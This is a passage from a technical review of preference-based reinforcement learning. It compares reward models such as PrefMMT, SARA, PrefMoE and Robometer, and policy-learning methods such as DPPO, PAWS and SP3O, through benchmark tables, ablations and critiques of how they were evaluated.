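PrefMMT had the best average in every group and the best score on eight of the 12 tasks. In AntMaze, it more than doubled the Preference Transformer's score on both large-maze datasets. Its smaller lead in locomotion comes mostly from the hopper's medium-replay data (84.4 against 69.2), where scores have varied widely between tests.

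On Meta-World, neither the Preference Transformer nor the recurrent model did better than the Markovian model, so reading the sequence did not help by itself on these tasks, even with human labels. Agents trained on the task reward also succeeded about 63% of the time. Since such different rewards led to the same result, the recordings may determine most of what the agents do. Training agents on a constant reward would have shown how much of their behaviour comes from the recordings.

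The Markovian model again looks weak in locomotion, scoring 29.7 on the hopper's medium-replay data. But the network that Hejna and Sadigh retuned averages 87.8 over the same four locomotion datasets, almost as much as PrefMMT, though it used 500 labels instead of 100 on two of them.

The spread between runs is also surprisingly small. On the hopper's medium-expert data, the Preference Transformer's scores have a standard deviation of 3, compared with 34 in the tests by Kim and colleagues. If the small deviations are right, chance can't explain PrefMMT's largest leads. But they also suggest that the training or evaluation was different, so it's risky to compare these scores with those in other papers.

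### Removing one encoder at a time

To find out which parts of the design matter, Zhao and colleagues tested two reduced versions.

| Version | Locomotion | AntMaze | Meta-World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the joint encoder | 71.3 | 37.8 | 62.5 |
| Without the separate encoders | 78.4 | 37.9 | 62.2 |
| Full PrefMMT | 88.3 | 56.4 | 73.1 |

Both reduced versions did worse than the full network on every task. They also had lower averages than the Preference Transformer in locomotion and AntMaze, so splitting states from actions doesn't improve results by itself.

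Without the joint encoder, each reward is the average of a number computed from the states and another computed from the actions, so it can't represent that pushing is good at a drawer handle and bad elsewhere. A Markovian network can represent this, yet it scored less than half as much in AntMaze. So most of the advantage over the Markovian model there must come from something other than the interaction between states and actions.

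The full network is also deeper than either reduced version, because its vectors pass through the separate encoders and then the joint one. Kim and colleagues had found that extra layers can improve the Preference Transformer. Zhao and colleagues did not test a Preference Transformer as deep as PrefMMT, so PrefMMT's lead could come partly from its depth.

### Predicting human choices on unseen pairs

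Few papers on these models directly check how well they predict new human choices. Zhao and colleagues did, by correlating each model's predicted labels with human labels on 50 unseen pairs of clips. They tested only the four tasks on which another model's agents had outscored PrefMMT's, and compared PrefMMT with that model, which was the Markovian model for closing a window and the Preference Transformer for the other three tasks. PrefMMT's predictions had the higher correlation on all four tasks.

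The window task is the most relevant here because a sequence model predicted people's choices better than a Markovian one, even though the sequence model's agents succeeded slightly less often (74.4% against 75.4%). But a correlation from 50 pairs is imprecise. If the true correlation were 0.5, about one sample in 20 would give one below 0.26 or above 0.68.

The coding of the labels could also distort the result. The label is 1 if the person preferred the first clip, 0 if they preferred the second and −1 if they were undecided. If the correlation uses these numbers, predicting indecision when a person preferred the first clip counts as a bigger error than predicting the opposite preference. The share of correct predictions would have been easier to interpret.

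### How a learned reward can beat the task reward

In all three groups, agents trained on PrefMMT's learned reward scored higher than agents trained on the task reward, although the benchmarks measure success at that same task. The learned reward can be easier to learn from, though it can't describe the task better than the task reward does.

In AntMaze, the task reward is zero except near the goal. Suppose reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and the discount factor is 0.99. For an ant 300 steps away, the discounted value of that reward is 0.0490. A step in the right direction raises it to 0.0495 and a step in the wrong direction lowers it to 0.0485, so the agent has to detect a difference of 0.001. A learned reward that keeps rising as the ant approaches the goal makes the better step much easier to recognise.

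On Meta-World, agents are scored only on whether they succeed, but the people who labelled the clips considered more than success. The instructions published by Zhao and colleagues told them that, if both clips showed faults, they should choose the one where the arm kept a normal posture for longer or opened the drawer wider. An agent that tries to open a drawer as wide as possible is more likely to pass the point that counts as success. PrefMMT's agents succeeded at opening the drawer 81% of the time, compared with 66% for agents trained on the task reward. But agents trained with the other reward models, which learned from the same labels, succeeded about 65% of the time, so the instructions don't explain why only PrefMMT benefited.

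In locomotion, the score is the task reward added up over an episode, so an agent trained on that reward should be hard to beat. In PrefMMT's tests, however, such agents were unusually easy to beat. They scored 58.3 on the hopper's medium-replay data, compared with 83.1 in the tests by Kim and colleagues. Averaged over the four locomotion datasets, PrefMMT's lead is 12 points over the task-reward agents in its own tests, but only 4 points over those in Kim and colleagues' tests, which averaged 84.4.

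A reward that scores higher than the task reward therefore suits the learning algorithm, but the higher score is weak evidence that the reward captures what the judges wanted.

### SARA: similarity to a set of preferred clips

All these models learn from each pair separately, which makes wrong labels harmful. Suppose a Bradley–Terry model gives a clip a 95% chance of being chosen. Labelling that clip the loser produces a gradient on the rewards 19 times as large as labelling it the winner.

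*Similarity as Reward Alignment* (Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz, 2025) proposes SARA, which separates the pairs into a set of preferred clips and a set of rejected clips, and puts clips from tied pairs in both. This discards the information about which clip beat which. But if the pairs were drawn at random and the judge made no errors, a clip better than 80% of the others would have an 80% chance of landing in the preferred set, so the sets still reflect the quality of the clips.

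A transformer first turns each clip into a single vector. During training, each set of clips is then split at random into two halves, and a second transformer turns each half into a vector $z$ of 16 numbers. The clips within a half attend to one another in the second transformer, as the steps within a clip do in the first.

The networks learn by SimCLR, a contrastive method from image recognition that pulls vectors of the same kind together and pushes other vectors apart. In its standard form, the loss for a half $i$ whose partner from the same set is $j$ is

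$$\ell_i=-\log\frac{\exp(\cos(z_i,z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(\cos(z_i,z_k)/\tau)}$$

The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones. SARA sets $\tau$ to 0.1. Suppose one half of the preferred set has a cosine of 0.9 with the other half, and cosines of 0.5 and 0.4 with the two halves of the rejected set. The loss for that half is 0.02. If the cosines are instead 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, the preferred and rejected sets are harder to tell apart, and the loss rises to 0.55.

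After training, SARA encodes the whole preferred set as one fixed vector $z_p^*$. The reward at step $t$ is the cosine similarity between this vector and the encoding of the agent's behaviour up to $t$. These rewards, like the Preference Transformer's, work with any reinforcement learning algorithm.

### What SARA does with time order

The first transformer adds a position encoding to each step, lets all steps attend to one another, and averages the resulting vectors over time. Without the position encodings, two clips with the same steps in a different order would get identical vectors, because neither attention nor averaging depends on order. With the encodings, the network can represent a fall near the end differently from a fall near the beginning, but only if it learns to do so before the averaging. Rajaram and colleagues also tried a causal mask, which either made no difference or slightly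 lowered the agents' scores.

SARA's reward is designed to reflect the behaviour so far instead of the current step, so a stumble can keep lowering the reward after the robot has recovered. The Preference Transformer's rewards can also end up reflecting earlier behaviour in this way.

### Tests with wrong labels

Wrong labels should do less damage in SARA because it never has to fit any single label. With 100 labelled pairs and no ties, each half of a set contains 50 clips. If 20% of the labels are wrong, about ten of those 50 clips belong in the other set. Training reshuffles the halves in every round, so the networks do best by relying on what most of the clips have in common.

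Rajaram and colleagues tested this by flipping some of the labels in six human-preference datasets, four for locomotion and two for a robot arm in a simulated kitchen. They trained agents with IQL, using eight seeds. The table gives the average score over the six datasets.

| Labels flipped | Preference Transformer | SARA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8 | 77.8 |
| 10% | 77.0 | 78.0 |
| 20% | 67.0 | 77.7 |
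| 40% | 61.2 | 70.7 |

With the original labels or 10% of them flipped, SARA and the Preference Transformer scored almost the same. With 20% flipped, the Preference Transformer's average score fell by ten points, while SARA's barely changed. Nearly four-fifths of the Preference Transformer's loss came from the two hopper datasets, where it dropped from 74.5 to 49.8 and from 89.6 to 68.1. On the other four datasets, SARA led by only three points on average.

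Both methods score suspiciously well with 40% of the labels flipped. If the labels were all correct to begin with, only 60% would still be right, and with 50% flipped they would contain no information. Much of the performance of agents that still score 61 or 71 probably comes from the recordings. Results with half the labels flipped would show how much.

A simple filter also recovered some of the performance that the Preference Transformer lost to wrong labels. Rajaram and colleagues excluded up to 30% of the labels from training, choosing those that fitted the model's predictions worst. With 20% of labels flipped, this raised the model's average score from 67.0 to 71.3. The harm from wrong labels therefore depends partly on the training method.

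Randomly flipped labels are probably more harmful than human errors. People mostly make mistakes when two clips are about equally good, and these mistakes do little harm because the Bradley–Terry formula already gives either choice a probability near one half. Random flips also reverse obvious choices, such as between walking and falling, and SARA tolerates these reversals particularly well.

Some evidence suggests that comparing large groups matters. On the hopper's medium-replay data, with the original labels, dividing each set into two, three or four parts gave scores of about 85. Dividing it into 16 parts lowered the score to 76.8 and raised the standard deviation from 3 to 19. Rajaram and colleagues also plotted the encoded clips from this dataset. Some clips that judges had preferred, but with low task reward, lay far from the centre of the preferred set, so the network had not simply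 learned to group clips by their labels.

Another experiment used preferences about the one-legged hopper to train the two-legged walker. Rajaram and colleagues copied the hopper's leg data into both of the walker's legs before training the encoder. Agents trained on the resulting rewards scored only a few points lower than agents trained on rewards from the walker's own labels. Since a good walker doesn't move both legs in the same way, the result suggests a rough reward for upright forward movement is enough on this dataset.

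None of these tests included a Markovian reward model, so they can't show whether SARA benefits from reading clips in order. A Markovian version could encode single steps and reward their similarity to the steps in preferred clips. If it tolerated wrong labels as well as SARA does, SARA's advantage would come from comparing sets.

### A bug in AntMaze

Rajaram and colleagues left AntMaze out of their tests because of a bug in how the environment randomises its goals. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* had reported the bug in 2023. In that paper's corrected version of the environment, leading offline algorithms scored below 12, even with the task reward.

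This bug matters for the comparison between sequence models and Markovian ones, because AntMaze is where the Preference Transformer had its clearest lead in 2023 and where PrefMMT had its clearest lead over both older models. All the reward models in a given test presumably faced the same bug, so their order may still be informative. But if the task reward leads to scores of 50 or 60 before the repair and below 12 after it, it is unclear what skill the original scores measure.

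### Several experts for judges who disagree

Judges can also disagree because they apply different standards. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrefMoE*, adapt PrefMMT to this problem by replacing its joint encoder with four, called experts. Each expert produces its own reward $\hat r_t^k$. A small network then looks at the segment as a whole and gives the experts weights $g_k$ that add up to 1:

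$$\hat r_t(\sigma)=\sum_{k=1}^{4} g_k(\sigma)\,\hat r_t^k(\sigma)$$

For example, if an expert that rewards speed gives a step a reward of 1 with a weight of 0.7, and one that rewards smoothness gives it −0.5 with a weight of 0.3, the combined reward is 0.55. An extra loss term keeps training from relying on only one expert.

The weights depend on the clip, not on the person judging it. If two people disagree about the same pair, the model still predicts the same probability for each of them. It can score different kinds of behaviour by different criteria, but this helps only if the disagreements correspond to those differences in behaviour.

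The tests used the crowdsourced Uni-RLHF labels for locomotion and AntMaze, and the PrefMMT labels for Meta-World. The new model had the highest average in all three groups, though no method was best on every task. The other methods were PrefMMT, a Markovian network and a Markovian ensemble that filters out doubtful labels. Yuan and colleagues argue that Markovian models struggle because a burst of fast movement may look good at each step and still lead to a fall. But a Markovian model can penalise the fall itself.

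### Preferences over teams

When several agents work together, a judge usually compares clips of the whole team. The reward model then has to infer which agents and which moments led to the preference. Zhu, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding Global Preferences*, use a chain of transformers to model how rewards depend on earlier events and on the other agents. They report large improvements in cooperative tasks and learned rewards that closely resemble those written by experts.

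An independent retest was less favourable. *Offline Multi-Agent Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Agent-aware Direct Preference Optimization* (Kou, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared four reward models on 24 datasets of battles in the game StarCraft, where each unit acts on its own limited view. The study mixed agents of different skill so that a good agent could be on the worse team. A scripted teacher labelled 500 pairs per dataset and also judged each agent separately. The table shows the average return over all 24 datasets.

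| Source of the agents' training signal | Average return |
|---|---|
| Markovian model | 1.4 |
| Recurrent model | 4.9 |
| Preference Transformer | 5.5 |
| Multi-agent transformer | 4.6 |
| Imitation of the recordings, without rewards | 5.3 |
| True reward | 8.9 |

The Preference Transformer beat the Markovian model on 20 of the 24 datasets. A script produced the labels, so human memory can't explain the result. Memory in the model may still help because each unit sees only part of the battlefield, and its earlier observations can supply some of what is missing. Early and colleagues described this kind of hidden state in the judge, whereas here it is in the game.

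The Preference Transformer's average was only slightly higher than plain imitation's, and the Markovian model's was far lower. The Markovian rewards must therefore have misled the agents, so the large gap between the two models doesn't mean that the transformer recovered the reward well. Some entries also look like copying errors, since the imitation results for two battles are identical.

In one of the hardest battles, Kou and colleagues plotted the multi-agent transformer's rewards against the true rewards and concluded that it had failed to reconstruct them. But the same network did best of the four when they used it only to predict which team the teacher would prefer and which agents deserved the credit, and trained the agents directly on those predictions.

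## Training a policy from judgements that depend on history, 2023–2026

The Preference Transformer and its successors can base each reward on the last 100 steps, but the policies and value functions trained on these rewards usually take only the current state as input. Kim and colleagues tried giving the agent a little information about the past, but scores fell. Other researchers trained policies on comparisons of whole segments instead of step-by-step rewards.

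### A perfect reward that the agent can't use

Suppose a corridor has three squares, with a key on the left (K), the agent in the middle (M) and a treasure on the right (T). The agent has three moves, and reaching T gives a reward of 1 if the agent has already been to K and 0 otherwise. The best plan is left, right, right.

A policy whose only input is the agent's position has to follow the same rule on every visit to M. If it always goes left, it never reaches the treasure, and if it always goes right, it arrives without the key. If it goes left with probability $p$, it succeeds with probability $p(1-p)$, because it has to go left on its first visit to M and right on its second. This probability is at most 25%, however accurate the reward is.

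An agent that learns from recordings can do even worse. Suppose the agent fetches the key first in half the recorded runs and goes straight to the treasure in the rest, and a reward model with memory labels all the runs correctly. Moving right from M then earned 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, so a Q-function that takes only the position as input gives this move a value of 0.5. Moving left leads to K and back to M, so its value is 0.5 discounted twice, or 0.49 with a discount factor of 0.99. The agent therefore goes right without the key and earns 0.

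The same averaging happens in implicit Q-learning (IQL), the algorithm behind most of the scores in the earlier tests. Its Q-function minimises a squared error, so it learns the average reward that similar states and actions received in the recordings. Any part of the reward that depends only on the past becomes noise. So if an agent without memory does well when trained on the Preference Transformer's rewards, the useful part of those rewards must have been largely predictable from the current state and action.

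AntMaze may contain a real case of this problem. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* attributes the bug in AntMaze's goals to the fact that the recordings are based on a new random goal in every episode, but the environment always uses the same one. With random goals, the best behaviour is to search every possible goal location, which is hard for an ant that can't remember where it has been. This could be one reason scores collapse once the bug is fixed.

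### Giving the agent the previous reward

Kim and colleagues tested agents that had some access to history. The policy and the value functions both received the state plus the reward that the model had predicted for the previous step. The agents learned from the same human labels as before, with eight runs each.

| Dataset | Transformer, state only | Transformer, previous reward added | Recurrent, state only | Recurrent, previous reward added |
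|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AntMaze average* | 49.4 | 37.8 | 24.3 | 20.0 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 84.5 | 55.8 | 57.9 | 15.8 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 69.0 | 79.8 | 38.6 | 55.8 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 71.3 | 67.1 | 77.0 | 41.9 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 110.1 | 105.0 | 110.4 | 94.2 |
| *Locomotion average* | 83.7 | 76.9 | 71.0 | 51.9 |

Scores fell by 6 to 17 points on all four mazes with the transformer's rewards. The drop in locomotion came entirely from the hopper's medium-replay data, and the average over the other three datasets hardly changed.

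Kim and colleagues suspect that the scores fell because IQL assumes a Markovian problem and its developers had tuned its settings for one. This is plausible, but they didn't retune it to check. They also report no results for agents given the task reward and an extra input of this kind, which would show whether the input lowers scores regardless of the reward.

The test is weak mainly because the previous reward is a single number and contains little information about the past. In the corridor, the previous reward at M is 0 whether or not the agent has the key, so adding it to the state wouldn't help. A learned reward might rise when the agent picks up the key, but the agent would see this for only one step. Early and colleagues had given their agents the recurrent network's whole hidden state. The closest equivalent here would be the transformer's 256-number output vector, or the last 100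 states and actions.

The extra input may also be unreliable, because the agent has to run the reward model while it acts, and its behaviour can differ from the recordings the model was trained on. The lower scores therefore don't show that agents perform better without a memory.

### Imitating the segments that a judge would prefer

Predicting which segment a judge will prefer is an ordinary classification problem, but the rewards for single steps have to be inferred. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* proposes a method, DPPO, that uses only the predicted preference labels.

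Its predictor is the Preference Transformer without the preference attention layer. It produces a vector for each step, combines the vectors and turns the result into one score for the segment. An extra loss term pushes the predicted preference between two heavily overlapping segments towards 50%, since a person could hardly tell them apart. Without this term, predictions could change sharply when a segment shifted by a few steps.

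The predictor then labels pairs of segments from a much larger set of recordings that no one has judged. It simply picks the segment that it considers more likely to win. The policy learns to act more like the winners ($\sigma^+$) than the losers ($\sigma^-$) by maximising

$$\log\frac{e^{-d(\pi,\sigma^+)}}{e^{-d(\pi,\sigma^+)}+e^{-\lambda d(\pi,\sigma^-)}}, \qquad d(\pi,\sigma)=\frac1H\sum_{t=1}^{H}\lVert\pi(s_t)-a_t\rVert$$

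where $\pi(s_t)$ is the action that the policy would take and $a_t$ is the recorded one. If $\lambda$ were 1, only the difference between the two distances would matter. A policy at distances of 0.2 and 0.6 would score −0.51, and so would one at distances of 1.2 and 1.6, although it acts like neither segment. With $\lambda=0.5$, the scores are −0.64 and −0.91, so the policy has a reason to stay close to the winner.

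The table compares DPPO with the Preference Transformer on human labels, over five runs. CQL is conservative Q-learning.

| Tasks | DPPO | Transformer with IQL | Transformer with CQL | Task reward with IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion (6 datasets) | 78.8 | 67.8 | 62.2 | 82.7 |
| Hand turning a pen (2) | 75.7 | 48.0 | 25.0 | 52.6 |
| Kitchen robot (2) | 51.0 | 44.1 | 13.2 | 54.7 |

In locomotion, more than half of DPPO's lead over the Preference Transformer with IQL comes from the hopper medium-expert dataset, where agents can do well even with a constant reward. On the kitchen tasks, most of the lead may come from the extra loss term for overlapping clips. Adding this term to the Preference Transformer raised its kitchen average from 44.1 to 49.4, but the entries for the two kitchen datasets are identical, which suggests a copying error.

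DPPO kept its large lead on the pen task after the same change. It also beat agents trained on the task reward by 23 points there, so a better account of human preferences can't fully explain the lead. Its developers suspect that value functions, which DPPO doesn't need, are hard to learn for a hand with 24 controls. They did not test DPPO with labels from a memoryless predictor, a comparison that would show how much the transformer contributes.

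DPPO depends heavily on the unjudged recordings. When *PAWS* later tested it without them, the agents DPPO trained swept an object into a hole only 9% of the time and inserted a peg 1% of the time, even with 500 labels.

### Using the policy's own probabilities as the score

*Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) also trains a policy without a reward model, but assumes that people judge by regret. If the agent's objective includes a bonus for randomness with weight $\alpha$, the optimal advantage of an action equals $\alpha\log\pi^*(a\mid s)$, where $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy. A segment's score is therefore $\alpha\sum_t\gamma^t\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$, and fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to the judges' choices trains the policy directly. On the 2023 human labels for locomotion tasks, this method averaged 84.8 and the Preference Transformer 88.1. Contrastive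 preference learning was 22 points ahead on the hopper's medium-expert data and 28 points behind on the walker's medium-replay data.

Hejna and colleagues suggest that the labels for the walker don't follow regret closely. They learned from Kim and colleagues that one person had labelled this dataset using rules planned in advance. Such labels are less informative about how people naturally judge a clip, whichever model fits them best.

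### Weighting whole segments in PAWS

*PAWS* argues against scoring single steps with a network trained on whole segments. A learner that weights each action by its own advantage will update the policy very differently if a three-step segment's total advantage of 2 is split into 0.5, 1 and 0.5 rather than 2, 0 and 0.

PAWS (preference learning with advantage-weighted segments) fits an advantage function $A$ to the labels by putting each segment's summed advantage into the Bradley–Terry formula. It then gives every action in a segment the same weight, based on that sum, and trains the policy to imitate the weighted actions:

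$$w(\sigma)=\exp\left(\frac1\beta\sum_{t}A(s_t,a_t)\right), \qquad \max_\pi\sum_{\sigma}w(\sigma)\sum_{t}\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$$

Both ways of dividing the total of 2 now lead to the same update.

Lowering the constant $\beta$ makes the imitation more selective. With $\beta=1$, three segments with totals of 2, 1 and 0 get 67%, 24% and 9% of the weight. With $\beta=0.5$, they get 87%, 12% and 2%. Choosing $\beta$ directly is awkward, so PAWS derives it from the effective number of segments, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, which is 2.0 for $\beta=1$ and 1.3 for $\beta=0.5$ in this example. In the experiments, this number was set to 10% of the segments for robot-arm tasks and 30% for locomotion.

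The table gives average success rates over ten Meta-World tasks, with ten runs each.

| Method | 50 labels | 500 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation without preferences | 46.2% | 57.3% |
| Markovian network with IQL | 48.9% | 70.7% |
| Inverse preference learning | 45.7% | 59.8% |
| Contrastive preference learning | 42.9% | 67.6% |
| Preference Transformer | 50.1% | 73.5% |
| PAWS, memoryless network | 50.8% | 78.3% |
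| PAWS, transformer | 51.6% | 78.2% |

With 500 labels, PAWS beat the Preference Transformer by about five percentage points, but with 50 labels they were almost level. The two versions of PAWS did equally well, so reading the whole segment brought no benefit. This was to be expected, because a program labelled the pairs by adding up how probable each action was under an expert policy.

A more direct test kept the same advantage functions but weighted each action by its own advantage. With 500 labels, success fell from 78% to 67% with the memoryless network and to 63% with the transformer. In another test, the transformer version learned its advantages from 64-step segments but weighted shorter pieces of them. Success fell from 78.2% with 64 steps to 75.8% with 32, 69.9% with 16 and 64.3% with 8.

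These results support the objection to scoring single steps, but the data suited PAWS, which imitates a bad action in a good segment as strongly as the good actions around it. The recordings came from four policies of different skill, so the actions within a segment tended to be equally good or equally bad. The researchers acknowledge that weights for single actions would probably work better if good and bad actions were mixed at random.

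Ten people who had not worked on PAWS also each judged 50 pairs on two tasks, and each training run used one person's labels.

| Method | Pressing a button | Opening a door |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation without preferences | 44.7% | 73.6% |
| Markovian network with IQL | 53.2% | 64.0% |
| Preference Transformer | 55.2% | 76.9% |
| PAWS, memoryless network | 56.2% | 86.0% |
| PAWS, transformer | 57.2% | 82.2% |

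On the door task, the Preference Transformer beat the Markovian network with IQL by 13 percentage points, but PAWS, using a memoryless network, did best of all. The way the policy learned from the scores therefore seems to have mattered more than whether the model could read the segment in order, and the Transformer's lead may not be evidence of memory in human judgement.

### Asking for preferences throughout training

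SP3O (segment pairwise proximal policy optimisation), developed by Assmus and colleagues, needs neither a reward model nor a value function. They assume that a judge adds up the rewards in a segment and then adds a guess about what will follow. For a segment of $L$ steps, the score is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{L-1}\gamma^{k-1}r(s_k,a_k)+\gamma^{L-1}\hat Q(s_L,a_L)$$

where $\hat Q$ is the judge's estimate of the return from the last step onwards if the policy on screen continues. Suppose one clip earns 2 and ends in a position worth 5, while another earns 4 and ends in a position worth 1. Without discounting, the scores are 7 and 5, so the model gives the first clip an 88% chance of being preferred. Summed reward alone would give it 12%.

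This model lies between summed reward and regret. Like the bootstrapped return of Marklund and Van Roy, it accounts for what may happen after the clip ends, without requiring the judge to know the best possible policy.

In each round, the agent acts in the environment, and SP3O cuts the recordings of its behaviour into segments and pairs them at random. Several judges vote on each pair. If a share $p$ of them prefer the first segment, the estimated difference between the two segments' scores is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, so 73% of the votes gives a difference of about 1. SP3O then makes all the actions in the better segment more probable and those in the worse one less probable, in proportion to this difference. A limit on each update keeps the policy from changing too fast.

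Assmus and colleagues show that, under their preference model, comparing segments points the policy in the same direction as comparing complete runs. They also derive a trade-off in segment length. If judges watch $N$ steps in total and their guesses about the future are wrong by at most $\nu$, then with probability $1-\delta$ the error in estimating a policy's value is at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{(L/N)\,\ln(2/\delta)}}{1-\gamma}+\nu\,\gamma^{L-1}$$

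Longer segments mean fewer comparisons, which raises the first term, but they also reduce the reliance on guesses, which lowers the second. With $\gamma=0.99$, lengthening segments from 5 to 50 steps multiplies the first term by 3.2 and reduces the weight on wrong guesses from 0.96 to 0.61. In tests with a simulated half-cheetah, the best segment length grew with the number of steps that judges could watch, as the formula predicts.

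SP3O was also tested on an ant and a swimmer, against three other methods that learn from preferences without a reward model. In the longest episodes, SP3O did best on each of the three robots with at least one of the segment lengths tried. However, the votes came from a program that used the rewards the agent later collected as $\hat Q$, so they followed the assumed preference model and reflected what happened after each recording ended.

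Collecting so many votes from people would also be impractical. Each pair received 50 votes, so 100 updates would take about 11 million votes in episodes of 1,000 steps with 20-step segments. Assmus and colleagues suggest the Preference Transformer as one way to reduce the number of human answers, but did not compare it with SP3O.

### Which methods can use the order of events

Whether these methods can learn that order matters depends on what ranks the segments.

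| Method | What ranks the segments | Can the order of the same steps matter? |
|---|---|---|
| DPPO | A transformer that scores the whole segment | Yes |
| Contrastive preference learning | A discounted sum of the policy's log-probabilities | Only through the discount |
| PAWS, memoryless network | A plain sum of advantages | No |
| PAWS, transformer | A sum of advantages that can depend on the whole segment | Yes |
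| SP3O | The judges' votes | Yes, but its theory allows only for discounting and the value of the last step |

Contrastive preference learning is a partial exception in the test on human labels. Because few labels were available, Hejna and colleagues first trained a whole-segment predictor, using the architecture of Kim and colleagues, to label more pairs. The order of steps in a segment could therefore affect those extra labels, but the policy's score was still a discounted sum.

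A preference model that ranks segments correctly doesn't give the policy a memory. In all the robot experiments, the policy saw only the current state. In the corridor, a clip in which the agent fetches the key first contains one move left from M and one move right. DPPO's policy always takes the same action in the same state, so it can copy only one of these moves and fails either way. If PAWS imitated only such clips, its policy would go left from M half the time and succeed in 25% of runs, the most any policy without memory can achieve.

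Language models don't have this limitation, because each word they produce can depend on all the text so far. DPPO and SP3O both work with them. People preferred answers from a model tuned with DPPO to those of the original model in 69.7% of 300 comparisons, against 66.7% for a model tuned with ordinary reinforcement learning, a difference that could be due to chance. Assmus and colleagues used SP3O to make a language model's output less toxic by comparing sentences instead of whole continuations. On short texts, it did about as well as the best competing method. As the texts grew longer, SP3O reduced toxicity faster, while the other methods slowed down. But a program scored each sentence by itself, so the labels didn't reward the model for taking account of earlier sentences, although it could.

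## Video reward models trained on comparisons of robot trajectories, 2026

The Preference Transformer learns one task from a few hundred judged pairs of clips, and its inputs are numbers such as joint positions and speeds. By 2026, robotics researchers were also building reward models meant to work on many robots and tasks, including new ones. These models take camera video and a written instruction, such as "put the bread in the oven". Most start from a vision-language model, a large network already trained to interpret images and text together.

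In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a vision-language model with four billion parameters, about 1,500 times as many as the Preference Transformer. Their training data contain more than a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot, along with videos of people. The resulting model, Robometer, learns partly from comparisons between videos. A program built these comparisons, so they show little about how people judge a sequence of events.

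### From two videos to a reward

Robometer takes an instruction and one or two videos, each reduced to eight frames. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues fixed the number of frames so that the network couldn't treat a video's length as a sign of its quality. They insert a learned progress token after each frame of the first video and a preference token after the second video. Attention is causal, so the output at a progress token depends only on the instruction and the frames so far, and the output at the preference token can depend on both videos.

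For each frame of the first video, the model uses these outputs to estimate how much of the task is done, from 0 to 1, and whether the task is complete. It also uses them to estimate the probability $P$ that the first video shows the better attempt.

The agent's reward is the model's progress estimate. During an attempt, the model computes this estimate from frames spread between the start and the present moment, so each reward can depend on everything so far. But eight frames spread over 240 steps are about 34 steps apart, and a brief slip can fall between them. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues acknowledge that this sampling limits the model's memory of specific past events.

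The training loss has one term for each prediction:

$$L=L_{\text{pref}}+L_{\text{prog}}+L_{\text{succ}}$$

The first term is the usual cross-entropy loss on the comparisons, except that the network outputs $P$ directly instead of computing it from two separate scores. For a successful attempt, the progress target at frame $t$ of $T$ is $t/T$, so the third of eight frames has a target of 0.375. The network predicts probabilities for ten levels of progress, and $L_{\text{prog}}$ is the cross-entropy between these probabilities and the target.

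In the Preference Transformer, a segment's score is an average of its rewards, so training on a preference label changes those rewards directly. Robometer predicts preference and progress with separate outputs, so a comparison can change the rewards only through the layers that both outputs share. The preference output also doesn't score videos individually, so it could rank video A above B, B above C and C above A.

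### Who made the comparisons

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues construct three kinds of comparison during training.

| Kind | Preferred video | Rejected video |
|---|---|---|
| Different outcomes | A successful or more complete attempt | A failed or less complete attempt at the same task |
| Different tasks | A robot doing what the instruction says | A robot doing something else |
| Rewound video | Part of a successful attempt | The same part played backwards, or forwards and then partly back |

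Training takes 6,500 steps of 64 comparisons each, or about 416,000 in total. None of them records a person's choice between two videos. The closest thing to a human preference comes from RoboArena, a collection of robot trials in which evaluators scored how much of the task each robot completed. A program turns these scores into comparisons by preferring the trajectory with the higher score. RoboArena supplies 12,379 trajectories, or 1.2% of the training data. A further 45,072 come from the training set of another reward model, RoboReward. That set also draws on RoboArena but adds failures that a vision-language model generated by rewriting instructions.

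Even the RoboArena scores contain no human judgement of timing. They indicate how far a robot got, but not whether a slip near the end bothered the evaluator more than one near the beginning.

Order does matter in the comparisons with rewound videos. When the rejected video is the preferred one played backwards, both contain the same frames, so a model that scored each frame alone and added up the scores would give each video a 50% chance of being preferred, as in the loop with the key and the treasure. But a network can usually get these comparisons right from the last frame alone, because the forward version ends with the task further along. The last frame is also enough for many of the comparisons between successes and failures.

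### What the comparisons add to the reward

To test the rewards, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues recorded failed, mediocre and successful attempts on six robot setups that were not in the training data. They used Kendall's $\tau$ to measure how well the final progress estimates ranked attempts at the same task. Kendall's $\tau$ is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

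| Version of the model | Average $\tau$ |
|---|---|
| Progress targets without comparisons | 0.292 |
| Comparisons added, but no failed attempts | 0.507 |
| Full Robometer | 0.643 |
| Full, without rewound videos | 0.480 |
| Full, without pairs from different tasks | 0.560 |
| Full, without pairs of different quality | 0.585 |
| Full, with the Bradley–Terry formula | 0.325 |

Comparisons therefore improve the progress estimates considerably, even though they don't act on those estimates directly. In the last row, the model gives each video its own preference score instead of judging the two together, and most of the benefit disappears. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues suggest that judging the videos together makes better use of attention, because the network can relate the frames of one video to those of the other.

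Rewound videos contribute more than either other kind of comparison, perhaps because they also come with falling progress targets, which teach the model that a later frame can be worse. But all these tests change the comparisons or the loss, and none shuffles or removes frames, so they don't show how much the model uses the earlier part of a video.

### Training and filtering with the reward

In one experiment, a real robot arm had to lift a bowl out of a dish rack and put it on the table. Its pretrained policy succeeded in 4 of 20 trials (20%). After about 40 minutes of practice with Robometer's rewards, it succeeded in 17 of 20 (85%), compared with 11 of 20 (55%) after practice with RoboReward, which scores attempts from 1 to 5.

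At every step before success, the agent received the progress estimate minus 1. This reward can't be positive, so the agent gained nothing by keeping the arm just short of the goal. The reward models were also used to detect success. RoboReward falsely detected success 45 times during training and Robometer never did, so Robometer's advantage may come as much from detecting success more accurately as from its step-by-step rewards.

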